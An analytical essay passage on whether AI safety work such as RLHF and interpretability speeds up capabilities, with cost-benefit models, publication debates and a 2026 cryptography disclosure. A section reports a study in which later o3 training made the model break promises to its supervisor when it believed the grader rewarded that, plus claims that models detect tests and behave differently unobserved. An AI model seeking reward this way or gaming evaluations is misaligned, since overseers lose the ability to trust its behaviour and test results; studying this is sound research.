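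Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but the two men had different totals in mind. Habryka was counting all investment in AI in 2023, including internal spending by Google and Microsoft, which he guessed was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of that, and Christiano said he would probably agree with a figure like that.

Habryka also tried to check whether he was giving one product too much credit. He guessed that investment varies from year to year by about half its total, or $100–250 billion, and that the success or failure of particular products explains half of this variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would then account for 8 to 20 percent of the variation due to products. Christiano had worried that if people credited every important event this generously, the effects would add up to far more than the real variation.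 He later pointed out that independent effects partly cancel, so their individual sizes can sum to more than the total variation. For example, 100 independent influences of $10 billion each would produce a typical swing of $100 billion, since √(100 × 10²) = 100.

They disagreed more about how the money affected timelines. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2 to 5 percent increase in investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, one to two weeks closer, and that a one-year increase would bring it less than a week closer. Overall, he thought ChatGPT's release had shortened timelines by one to four weeks.

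Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building AGI, and so would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar as average AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he also expected the extra investment to attract still more, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

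The midpoint of Habryka's range is about five times the midpoint of Christiano's. Both estimates are guesses, and a factor of five is small compared with the factor of 40 million in the flu dispute. But both are estimates of the effect of releasing ChatGPT, and the case against RLHF depends on how much of that effect came from RLHF.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which makes the method responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks of acceleration. Christiano thought that a version with only supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If RLHF contributed a tenth of the impact, his estimate for the method falls to between one and three days. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because Habryka and Christiano disagree about how much impact the supervised-only version, which OpenAI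 never released, would have had.

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and directly reached a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He had seen comparisons between a supervised version of GPT-3.5 and a later one trained with RLHF, and the difference was real but modest. Habryka answered that commercial success depended on how rarely a chatbot said something terrible. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka took it as an example of the best a company could do without RLHF and called it economically unviable.

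Sydney is weak evidence, because outsiders could only guess how Microsoft had trained it. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) provides better evidence from a controlled setting. It reports that models trained with RLHF wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had only supervised training. That is a large advantage, but on a single task. Zhou (2026), in *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, credits OpenAI's training pipeline with making ChatGPT such an improvement over GPT-3, but that pipeline also includes supervised fine-tuning. Supervised training alone would probably have produced a worse product, and perhaps one that needed closer oversight,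 but the public would still have been impressed.

The other counterfactual is whether somebody else would have developed RLHF. Habryka noted that, years after GPT-3, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF pipeline. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano was confident that others would have used the method once it became commercially important. He believed that John Schulman's team, which he thought had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if people had warned him that it would speed up commercialisation.

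If Christiano is right, RLHF and ChatGPT mostly brought forward investment that would have come anyway. He expected the public to discover what language models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. Getting ten billion dollars four months early shortens timelines much less than getting ten billion that would otherwise never have come.

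If the harms of RLHF are discounted because someone would have developed it anyway, the benefits should be too. Habryka recalled that people working on RLHF had told him it might well not happen without them, which made their work sound valuable. They could not then excuse the harm by saying that RLHF was inevitable. Christiano said that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, and that the benefit was starting the next stage of safety research sooner. This position is consistent, but it makes the benefit temporary, like the harm.

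The argument against his own impact that he found most convincing was that most of the follow-up research worked poorly on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

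### Does a small head start grow?

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, made a broader case against this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Miotti argued that early progress compounds, so a small push now could bring a catastrophe much closer. Miotti also argued that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher excused their own because others would soon do the same work.

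The second point is sound, but the first does not follow from exponential growth. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a discovery suddenly raises it by 2 percent. The discovery brings every later milestone closer by

ln(1.02) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 0.029 years

or about 10 days. The absolute gap in capability widens over time, but the gap in dates stays at 10 days. Readers who replied to Miotti noticed that the "small increase" in the essay's graph was about a doubling of capability, which at this rate would bring the catastrophe a year closer. A small push can still have large effects if it attracts investment that would never otherwise have come, as Habryka feared, but that needs separate evidence.

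Christiano thought that slower progress later would offset part of the acceleration. If people avoid a useful and fairly obvious technique, they underestimate what AI can do, and progress is faster when somebody finally uses it. Researchers call the unused potential an overhang. One reply to Miotti gave a numerical example. Suppose that making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because chips and staff still take time to accumulate. If time close to the danger is twice as useful for safety work as time now, the half year gained later makes up for the year lost now. The reply did not use the overhang to justify acceleration in general, because it also said that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3.

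Miotti mainly demanded a higher standard of evidence. Money and prestige reward people who find reasons to advance capabilities, Miotti argued, so a convincing argument for doing so is not enough: "The case should be overwhelming." The incentive is real, but this standard sets no limit on how much benefit people should give up. A researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and elsewhere replied that, in his experience, the pressures on safety researchers mostly ran the other way. Colleagues admired people who avoided capabilities work, and the thought of contributing to human extinction was frightening. If both biases exist, demanding overwhelming evidence from only one side could easily make the judgment worse.

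### The three-number model

In reply to Miotti, Christiano proposed a simple estimate of the harm that safety researchers do if they choose their projects without worrying about side effects. It uses three numbers:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1 to 10 percent, depending on the definition.
- *B* is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, compared with what the same person would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent.
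- *C* is how bad it is to speed up capabilities by a month, compared with how good it is to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10, because faster capabilities also leave less time for everything else that makes the world safer.

The harm as a share of the benefit is then

harm ÷ benefit = *A* × *B* × *C*

With *A* at 10 percent, the ratio of harm to benefit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. In a year, safety researchers move their own field forward by 12 months and capabilities forward by 10 percent of 10 percent of a year, or 0.12 months. A month of capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the harm cancels 1.2 of the 12 months. With *A* at 1 percent, it cancels 0.12 months, or 1 percent of the benefit.

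Christiano then adjusted the calculation, which had counted only capabilities research, because better chips, more trained staff and experience with products also shorten timelines. He put research at less than 30 percent of the total, which lowers the range to about 0.3 to 3 percent. His own estimate was about 1 percent.

The table changes one number at a time, starting from *B* = 10 percent and *C* = 10, and leaves out this correction.

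| Assumption | Harm ÷ benefit if *A* = 1% | Harm ÷ benefit if *A* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's values | 1% | 10% |
| *B* = 100%: safety work speeds up capabilities as much as direct work does | 10% | 100% |
| *B* = 1,000%: it speeds them up ten times as much | 100% | 1,000% |
| *C* = 1: a month of each matters equally | 0.1% | 1% |
| *C* = 100: faster capabilities are far worse | 10% | 100% |

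Christiano found the disagreement over *B* the most interesting. He wrote that many people in the safety community seemed to put it near 100 percent, and closer to 1,000 percent for good alignment work. At 100 percent, he said, side effects would become "worth thinking about". That is rather mild, since with *A* at 10 percent they would cancel the whole benefit before his correction and 30 percent of it afterwards.

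Those who favour a high *B* argue that safety researchers have unusually good ideas about how to build advanced AI, and RLHF is their main example. Christiano replied that AI progress had depended much more on spending money to train bigger models than on clever ideas. To the extent that people who cared about safety had sped up AI, he thought they had done so mainly by training GPT-3, which they intended as a capabilities advance. That would make training GPT-3 direct capabilities work, which does not count as a side effect in the model.

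*C* is also open to dispute. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment research has to be done in sequence, whereas many people can work on capabilities in parallel. If so, hiring more safety researchers would not easily make up for lost months, and *C* would be higher. Christiano disagreed and thought Soares had given little evidence for this claim.

The harm-to-benefit ratio also determines how much extra weight harm would need to justify rejecting safety work as a whole. The weight *w* has to exceed 10 if the harm is 10 percent of the benefit, and 100 if it is 1 percent. The vaccine experiments suggested weights between about 1.3 and 3, so under Christiano's figures, ordinary omission bias would not be enough to reject safety work. Anyone who rejects it because of its side effects must either hold a very different view of *A*, *B* and *C* or doubt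 that the work makes AI safer.

A project can still do net harm when the average project does not, and RLHF may have had a much larger side effect than most safety research. If the exchange rate *C* is 10 and RLHF brought powerful AI four days closer, as Christiano's guess implies, it had to advance safety research by 40 days to break even. On Habryka's figures of 4 to 8 weeks, the requirement is 40 to 80 weeks. Christiano thought that *C* had been much lower than 10 in the past, when few people were making useful preparations. If *C* is 2, the requirement falls to 8 days on his figures and 8 to 16 weeks on Habryka's. It seems plausible that RLHF advanced safety research by a few months, since so much later safety research used it, but a year and a half is harder to believe if others would soon have developed the method.

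### A rule or an estimate?

Dan Hendrycks argued with Christiano about what researchers should do when they cannot estimate such quantities well. Hendrycks agreed that the underlying goal was to improve safety relative to capabilities, but he thought researchers would pursue it badly if they judged case by case. In his view, they are uncertain, face competitive pressure, and have strong incentives to persuade themselves that an impressive result is also good for safety. He thought they should therefore aim for minimal side effects on general capabilities and measure whether they have succeeded.

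Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, which people follow when they choose. For example, a doctor may accept that the best treatment is whatever helps the patient most but still follow a checklist, because tired doctors make more mistakes when they trust their own judgment. Hendrycks applied this distinction to safety research.

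Christiano wanted to compare the quantities. He proposed scoring a project as

safety progress − *X* × acceleration of timelines

where *X* is the exchange rate between the two. By this standard, a project with 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities is better than one with 1 unit of safety and no capabilities as long as *X* is below 9. He measured units by the labour they take, and his three-number model puts *X* at no more than 1, because a given amount of work makes less difference in the much larger field of capabilities research. A strict rule would choose the second project and give up most of the available safety.

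He also doubted that researchers could obey the rule without abandoning important topics. Companies hesitate to deploy AI systems that are unreliable or state falsehoods confidently, so any method that fixes these problems will make AI more valuable. He estimated that putting 30 percent of safety topics off limits would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety research by 30 percent. That is a large loss to accept to avoid a harm equal to 1 to 10 percent of the benefit.

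Hendrycks replied that commercial value is different from general capability. Research on adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. He distinguished honesty, or reporting what the model internally represents as true, from accuracy, which requires the model to know more. He could not name a leading model that interpretability research had made more accurate. So the rule left plenty of safety work to do. Learning from human preferences did worse on his test, because people prefer smarter models and training on their ratings rewards general ability.

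This narrower definition makes the rule easier to follow but ties it less closely to the harm. Hendrycks said that InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier and brought billions of dollars into AI. Much of that harm, if it was one, came from commercial interest. An honesty method that made chatbots trustworthy enough for banks to use could pass his test and also attract billions. He has acknowledged that making AI safer makes it easier to sell, but he considers this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities.

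Christiano wrote that the demand for minimal side effects looked like deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have good results, but that most of the good arguments for deontology do not apply in this case. He seems right about most of them. One argument is that nobody should use a person as a mere means, but a method that brings AI a few days closer does not single anyone out for sacrifice. Another is that people need to be able to trust promises, but nobody has promised to avoid side effects. Hendrycks, however, was relying on a third argument for firm rules, that people make self-serving mistakes when they calculate consequences.

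A strict rule can be right even when harms and benefits should be weighed equally, if following it leads to better results by that standard. Suppose researchers propose 100 projects with side effects. Seventy would each reduce risk by one unit on balance, and 30 would each increase it by two. Biased reviewers approve all the good projects and 20 of the bad ones. With harms and benefits weighed equally, the approved projects reduce risk by 70 − 40 = 30 units, which is better than the zero from a ban. If each bad project instead increases risk by five units, the same approvals add 30 units of risk under the same equal weighting, and the ban is better.

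For AI safety research, the case for a ban therefore depends on whether there are a few very harmful projects that reviewers would fail to recognise. RLHF might be one of them if it shortened timelines by two months, but a ban would have been wrong to stop it if the effect was only four days. Until somebody establishes how quickly AI would have advanced without RLHF, its history cannot support a ban, and supporters would need evidence from other projects.

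A rule also affects people whose work would never have had much influence. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, written by a newcomer to the field, applied Christiano's three numbers to single publications. The newcomer later added a note saying that trying to avoid even the slightest advance in capabilities had held back their progress. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had warned in a comment that such fears leave many newcomers anxious and unable to work.

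A better rule would be less strict. When two projects promise similar gains in safety, researchers should choose the one with the smaller side effect. They lose little by doing so and don't need to estimate timelines. When a promising project has a large side effect, somebody who gains nothing from it should estimate the harm and benefit, and reduce the researchers' forecast of the benefit if past forecasts have been too high. A stricter presumption makes more sense for people who train more capable models to study their dangers. Christiano was more sympathetic to a restriction in that case, because the acceleration is larger and researchers can often wait until such models exist anyway.

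He also thought critics should object to the way OpenAI released ChatGPT rather than to the research behind it. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before then and used it for research without publicity, even though it believed a public demonstration would help raise money. Developing a safety method and releasing a free product to the whole world are separate decisions, and most of the disputed weeks came from the release.

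### What the 2026 evidence says about its value

The amount RLHF needed to improve safety depends on those weeks. Whether it improved safety that much depends on whether training on ratings gives models the goal of helping or the goal of being rated highly. Models with either goal are hard to tell apart because they give the same answers whenever the ratings are accurate.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that care about their developers' wishes from models that seek reward. They further trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set said the reverse. They then gave both copies a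 coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A model that cared about its developers' wishes should follow the leadership in both cases, whereas a reward-seeking model should follow the grader.

They ran the test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
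|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training made the model much more responsive to the grader's perceived preferences. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat for reward was more than twice as responsive to the grader as the original model.

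The o3 run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these results do not measure RLHF itself, and the versions tested differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. But RLHF also trains a model against a grader, the reward model, and could have the same effect. If it did, more RLHF would not necessarily help, because a model that correctly predicts what its graders like will score well and leave training nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could also pass safety tests and behave differently where nobody is checking.

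This lowers the estimated value of RLHF as a lasting solution, which Christiano never claimed it was. It also gives some support to his argument that researchers learn about failures by building systems and studying them. Only part of that learning can be credited to RLHF, since companies would have used reinforcement learning to make models better at coding even if no one had invented RLHF. Applying the same counterfactual to harms and benefits therefore lowers the estimates of both.

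Christiano had become much more worried by November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto shortly after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards models for scoring highly rather than for helping people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

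Christiano told the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and thought no single approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

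None of this shows that he was wrong to work on RLHF. A method can be worth developing and still fall far short of what is needed, and anyone arguing that it did more harm than good would still have to show how much time was lost because of it. His proposals in 2026 also fit the distinction he drew in 2023 between side effects and direct work on capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

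His warning affects the three-number model. He had expected *C* to rise as more people began to prepare for dangerous AI, because losing a month would then mean losing more than a month of safety research. If *C* is now 100 and his other figures still hold, the harm from side effects is 10 to 100 percent of the benefit before his correction, and 3 to 30 percent after it. Most safety projects would still be worth doing, but one with a side effect several times the average might not be, and researchers would have much more reason to estimate side effects before they start.

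## Publishing or withholding safety research: interpretability and cryptography

Publishing a safety result lets other safety researchers check it and build on it, but it also gives the result to people building stronger models, and publication can't be undone. Most of the debate over whether to publish has been about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it computes an answer.

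### From understanding a network to building a better one

Most large language models rely on attention, a mechanism that compares each word in a text with the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation. State space models avoid this by reading the text in order and keeping a running summary. Their computation grows as *n* log *n* for a text of *n* words, so a 10,000-word text takes only about 13 times as much as a 1,000-word one. But in 2022 they were still worse at language than models with attention.

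Anthropic researchers found that language models contain "induction heads", small mechanisms that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever came after it. If "Marie Curie" has appeared once in a text, an induction head makes "Curie" a likely guess the next time "Marie" comes up. The finding was about how existing models work, but designers could also learn from it what a replacement for attention would have to do.

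"Hungry Hungry Hippos", the December 2022 paper that introduced the H3 architecture, used it in this way. The researchers tested state space models on small artificial tasks that required this kind of recall, saw them fail, and changed the design until it succeeded. The paper cited Anthropic's work as an inspiration, as did the paper on Hyena, an architecture that built on H3.

Safety researchers on Twitter were alarmed, because the worry that interpretability would speed up AI had until then been mostly theoretical. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that earlier papers had also credited interpretability with improvements. As far as he knew, none of those improvements had reached the leading models or lasted as models grew.

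That reassurance has since become weaker. Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later co-designed Mamba, which simplified H3's basic block, and several companies have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed to this. The recall tasks were one of many influences on the designs, and the designers might have noticed that their models were bad at recall without hearing of induction heads.

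Interpretability could also help in less specific ways. Someone who knows which parts of a network matter may be able to store the rest less precisely, so the model runs faster. A tool that shows why a model made a mistake is useful to anyone who wants to fix it, whether or not they care about safety.

### Publish, share privately or say nothing

Marius Hobbhahn and Chan responded to the alarm over H3 in April 2023 by asking which interpretability research to publish. They thought there was no general answer, and that the decision should depend mainly on how much a finding would advance alignment relative to capabilities. They recommended that researchers widely publish work with little potential to advance capabilities, and at first share work with high potential to do so only with a few trusted people and organisations.

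They pointed out that most past progress in AI had come from broad insights and trial and error, with little help from detailed understanding of networks. But they expected interpretability tools to become useful for safety and for capabilities at about the same rate, so the lack of harm so far might only mean the tools were not yet good enough to matter. They also thought a few publications would have most of the impact. A researcher who has published five minor results without doing harm therefore has little reason to assume a major one will be safe.

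Stephen Casper, one of several researchers who gave opinions on publishing interpretability research, said that techniques for making networks easier to interpret often make them perform worse, and that this makes the techniques especially good candidates for publication. He also thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Neel Nanda likewise cared more about which projects researchers choose than about whether they publish the results.

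Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, argued for keeping some of this research private. He supported interpretability, guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and accepted that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to make a real difference to safety would first find serious capabilities improvements, and would need to go private before then. He preferred a network across organisations whose members share findings freely with each other and commit not to use them to build stronger models. He added that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with open capabilities research, which he considered a much bigger problem.

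One writer replied to Soares that he underestimated the harm of secrecy by thinking of interpretability as a series of insights. Much of it is software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The writer would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their own models.

In 2024 a LessWrong contributor went much further and asked people to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. The contributor argued that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people and money are going into the easier task, so nearly any published idea will help that task more. On this view, even repeating an idea that is already public does some harm, because it draws more attention to the idea. The contributor wanted researchers to share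 their work privately with people they trust, or to keep it to themselves if they had no safe way to share it.

The point about small effects is correct only if the direction of the net effect is known. Every publication has some effect on both safety and capabilities, and finding the direction requires comparing the two. The appeal's author mostly assumed the answer, but was more moderate when questioned, saying that the aim was to make people weigh the decision at all, and that research on what goals to give an AI, as opposed to how to instil them, was usually fine to publish.

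Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, doubted that ideas were worth so much. Good ideas for improving capabilities are hard to find, and persuading anybody to try them is harder still, because every researcher already has a favourite. In his view, knowledge of which ideas work is what's scarce, and getting it usually takes experiments. This suggests a more practical test than the appeal offered. A speculative remark about how networks might work is very unlikely to speed anyone up, but a researcher who has trained models to show that a new trick saves 20 percent of the computation should think hard before publishing it.

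### Ten percent faster or half as fast

Ryan Greenblatt, also a safety researcher, answered the 2024 appeal with a calculation. More than ten times as many people were working directly on capabilities as on safety. If safety researchers are as talented as capabilities researchers, moving all of them to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities progress by less than 10 percent. But if they all stopped publishing, safety research might slow down by half.

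Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and publishing speeds up capabilities research by the full 10 percent, the worst assumption. Dangerous AI then arrives after 10 ÷ 1.1, or about 9.1 years, and safety researchers get 9.1 years of work done. With secrecy they have all ten years, but if they work at half speed, as supposed earlier, they get five years of work done. Secrecy would be the better choice only if publishing more than doubled the speed of capabilities research.

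If secrecy slows safety research by only 5 percent, researchers complete 9.5 years of work in secret. Under the worst assumption about how much publishing hastens dangerous AI, they complete 9.1 years in the open, so secrecy becomes the better choice. If publishing hastens it only a tenth as much, as Christiano assumed in his three-number model, dangerous AI arrives after 9.9 years and publishing is better again. The calculation ignores other uses of the extra time, such as passing laws, and counting them would favour secrecy somewhat.

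A commenter objected that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to the number of people doing it, citing RLHF. Greenblatt was sceptical of the example. He agreed that the conclusion would fail if safety researchers were much better at improving capabilities by accident than capabilities researchers are on purpose, but he did not believe they were. That does seem unlikely for a field as a whole, but it is less unlikely for one exceptional paper, which is why Hobbhahn and Chan wanted case-by-case decisions and why a field-wide average is not enough to make them.

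### Asking the same of harms and benefits

Critics and defenders of interpretability have both been selective about its record. Defenders noted that it had hardly ever produced a lasting improvement in capabilities. A critic answered that it had produced just as few improvements in alignment, and that many more papers had tried to use it for capabilities. Chan agreed that it had done as little for alignment, but argued that if interpretability is too weak to help with safety, it is probably too weak to help much with capabilities.

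The critic mainly argued that a general insight will help capabilities more than alignment because capabilities are easier to advance, but this does not follow. If capabilities are easy to advance because there are many ways to improve them, one more way adds little, while the first workable approach to an alignment problem could be extremely valuable. The critic's advice to study something specific to safety, such as how a model represents its goals, is sounder, because any use of the results is then likely to be a safety use. However, narrow research may miss dangers nobody has thought of.

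More recent evidence complicates the case for publishing interpretability research for the sake of safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several cases in which such research improved models. In 2013, a method for seeing which parts of an image a network responds to helped its inventors find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3, and a discovery about how vision models work internally led to better vision models. Potts also includes the methods that let language models handle much longer texts, which came from studying how earlier models kept track of word order.

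He had no comparable safety success to report. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability to find the cause.

Potts was answering sceptics who call the field useless, so he had a reason to count its achievements generously. He included informal analysis that many people would not call interpretability, and he did not estimate how much later the same improvements would have come without interpretability research. Even so, his list is a reason to raise the estimated harm of publishing and lower the estimated benefit. It doesn't justify setting the benefit to zero, since the methods are young and he still expected them to help with safety in the long run. He advised the field to achieve more concrete improvements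 in models and to diversify away from safety. If researchers follow this advice, the side effects on capabilities will probably grow.

### What the fear of doing harm costs researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Some of its researchers became reluctant to discuss their thinking with alignment researchers elsewhere, even in person, because they feared that their way of thinking would spread to the wider alignment community and from there to OpenAI. One person involved later judged that they had too little evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

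Unlike researchers at an institute, who can at least talk freely among themselves, people who are new to the field and work alone have nobody to talk to. Nanda thought their fear of harmful side effects was misplaced, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce good research, let alone a real advance in capabilities. Even a critic who believed that the alignment field had done major damage by speeding up AI agreed with him. The critic was concerned about experienced people who had made real progress on the problem.

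The newcomer who had applied Christiano's three numbers to single publications defended a quick check before publishing, because it would take a few minutes and the consequences of a mistake "can be irreversible". Nanda replied that the check involved "ridiculously hard questions" about indirect effects, which he struggled to answer for his own work. He also said he would write fewer blog posts if he had to ask a senior researcher for approval each time.

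He also objected to the word "irreversible". Almost any internet comment has irreversible consequences, so someone who cites this as a reason for silence must also show that the consequences are likely to be large. This is a useful correction to the argument from option value, because the value of keeping a choice open is proportional to what might go wrong, and for a beginner's blog post that is close to nothing. The newcomer later withdrew strong support for the original post and endorsed Nanda's position, having been "simply too new to the field" to judge how dangerous research might be.

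The broadest attack on this kind of caution was *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, by the pseudonymous writer 307th (2023). It criticized "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI risk leave the field, avoid promising topics or don't publish. It did not target slowdowns that governments impose or companies agree on. 307th thought withdrawal would slow AI only slightly, while AI companies would have fewer employees who care about safety, and alignment researchers would have less access to good models. People worried about AI risk would also lose credibility, because the public takes warnings about AI more seriously when they come from people who helped to build it. 307th also argued that nobody can work out how to align a general intelligence without learning something about how to build one, so researchers who avoid everything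 relevant to capabilities will avoid the most promising alignment work.

In a later comment, 307th suggested that fear makes people suspicious of uncertain benefits and leads them to overestimate the likelihood of uncertain harms. Frightened people doubt that AI researchers who worry about risk make everyone safer by making the worry more respectable. Yet they readily believe that a capabilities paper makes everyone less safe by shortening timelines, although both claims rest on chains of unmeasured steps.

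Small differences in how people judge each step compound. Suppose a harm and a benefit each depend on four steps, and the true chance of each step is 50 percent. The harm and the benefit then each have a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. A worried researcher who puts each step towards the harm at 60 percent and each step towards the benefit at 40 percent gets 13 percent for the harm and 2.6 percent for the benefit. This has the same effect as setting the weight *w* at five, which is more than the vaccine experiments suggested, but the researcher can sincerely say that they weighed both sides equally. An enthusiast who leans the other way at each step makes the opposite mistake.

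The evidence that alignment researchers weigh possible harms more heavily than possible benefits is anecdotal. One could test for this tendency by giving them pairs of equally long arguments, one ending in a harm and the other in a benefit, and asking how likely they think each step is.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agreed that most of the downsides were real but objected to 307th's suggestion that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce risk. Byrnes replied that timelines are part of the risk because they determine how long people have to prepare. An action that shortens them slightly and brings a large safety benefit is worth taking, but some actions shorten them a lot for little benefit, and someone who never thinks about timelines can't tell the two kinds apart. He also denied that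 critics of the leading AI companies secretly doubted their own position, saying that many were quite sure the world would be safer if OpenAI had never existed.

Byrnes added a case in which staying silent does little harm. Suppose a researcher has an idea that, if correct, everyone building advanced AI will necessarily discover. The researcher can keep thinking about it privately and discuss it openly once somebody else publishes it. This is an unusual use of counterfactual reasoning, because the fact that others will find the idea anyway becomes a reason to wait. It works only if the safety research that depends on the idea can wait too. Byrnes decides case by case what to publish, and said he finds this stressful and never knows whether he has decided correctly.

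### The unilateralist's curse

There is a statistical argument for holding back that does not depend on fear or on giving harm extra weight. Suppose ten researchers have independently discovered the same dangerous method, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. It takes only one of them to make it public. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Each person is right nine times out of ten, but the group is wrong about two times out of three because its most optimistic member decides for everybody, and that person is likely to have made the largest error. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

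Greater care by each researcher helps only up to a point. To bring the group's chance of error down to 10 percent, each researcher would need an error rate of about 1 percent. Voting is far more effective. If the ten researchers publish only when at least six of them think the result is safe, and their errors are independent, they will wrongly publish about one time in 7,000. A researcher who cannot organise a vote can still ask why nobody else has published the result. If others have probably had it for a while without publishing, that is evidence that it is dangerous.

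The argument assumes that publishing would be harmful. If it would be beneficial, it is good that any one of ten people can do it. The argument also assumes that several people have the same result and judge it separately, so it does not apply to a researcher with an original idea, because nobody else is deciding whether to publish it. If all ten people rely on one expert who is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance that any of them is wrong is also 10 percent, and the curse disappears.

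The curse can also block good research when any one reviewer can stop publication. Suppose a safe and useful paper needs the approval of ten reviewers, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 65 percent. A laboratory that responds to the curse by giving more people a veto can therefore suppress most of its good research, whereas a majority decision protects against both publishing dangerous work and blocking safe work.

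### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Much of the encryption that protects the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of this encryption while testing unreleased models. The findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

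The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Both had planned to switch to post-quantum cryptography themselves in several years' time, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

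The cryptography case differs from the H3 case in almost every important respect. The harm from a leak is clear, since somebody would use the methods to read private messages or forge digital signatures. There is a known remedy, and the companies know who has to apply it. Most importantly, publishing becomes less dangerous as people adopt the remedy, so keeping the methods secret for a year or two protects people in the meantime. An interpretability finding that might speed up AI has no such remedy, and nobody can say when it would become safe to publish.

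Anthropic withheld one result, but on November 30 it had published AI-assisted findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that an attack based on these findings would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use today. Publishing them therefore gave designers useful information while giving attackers almost nothing for now. Withholding one result and publishing the other is consistent with giving harms and benefits equal weight.

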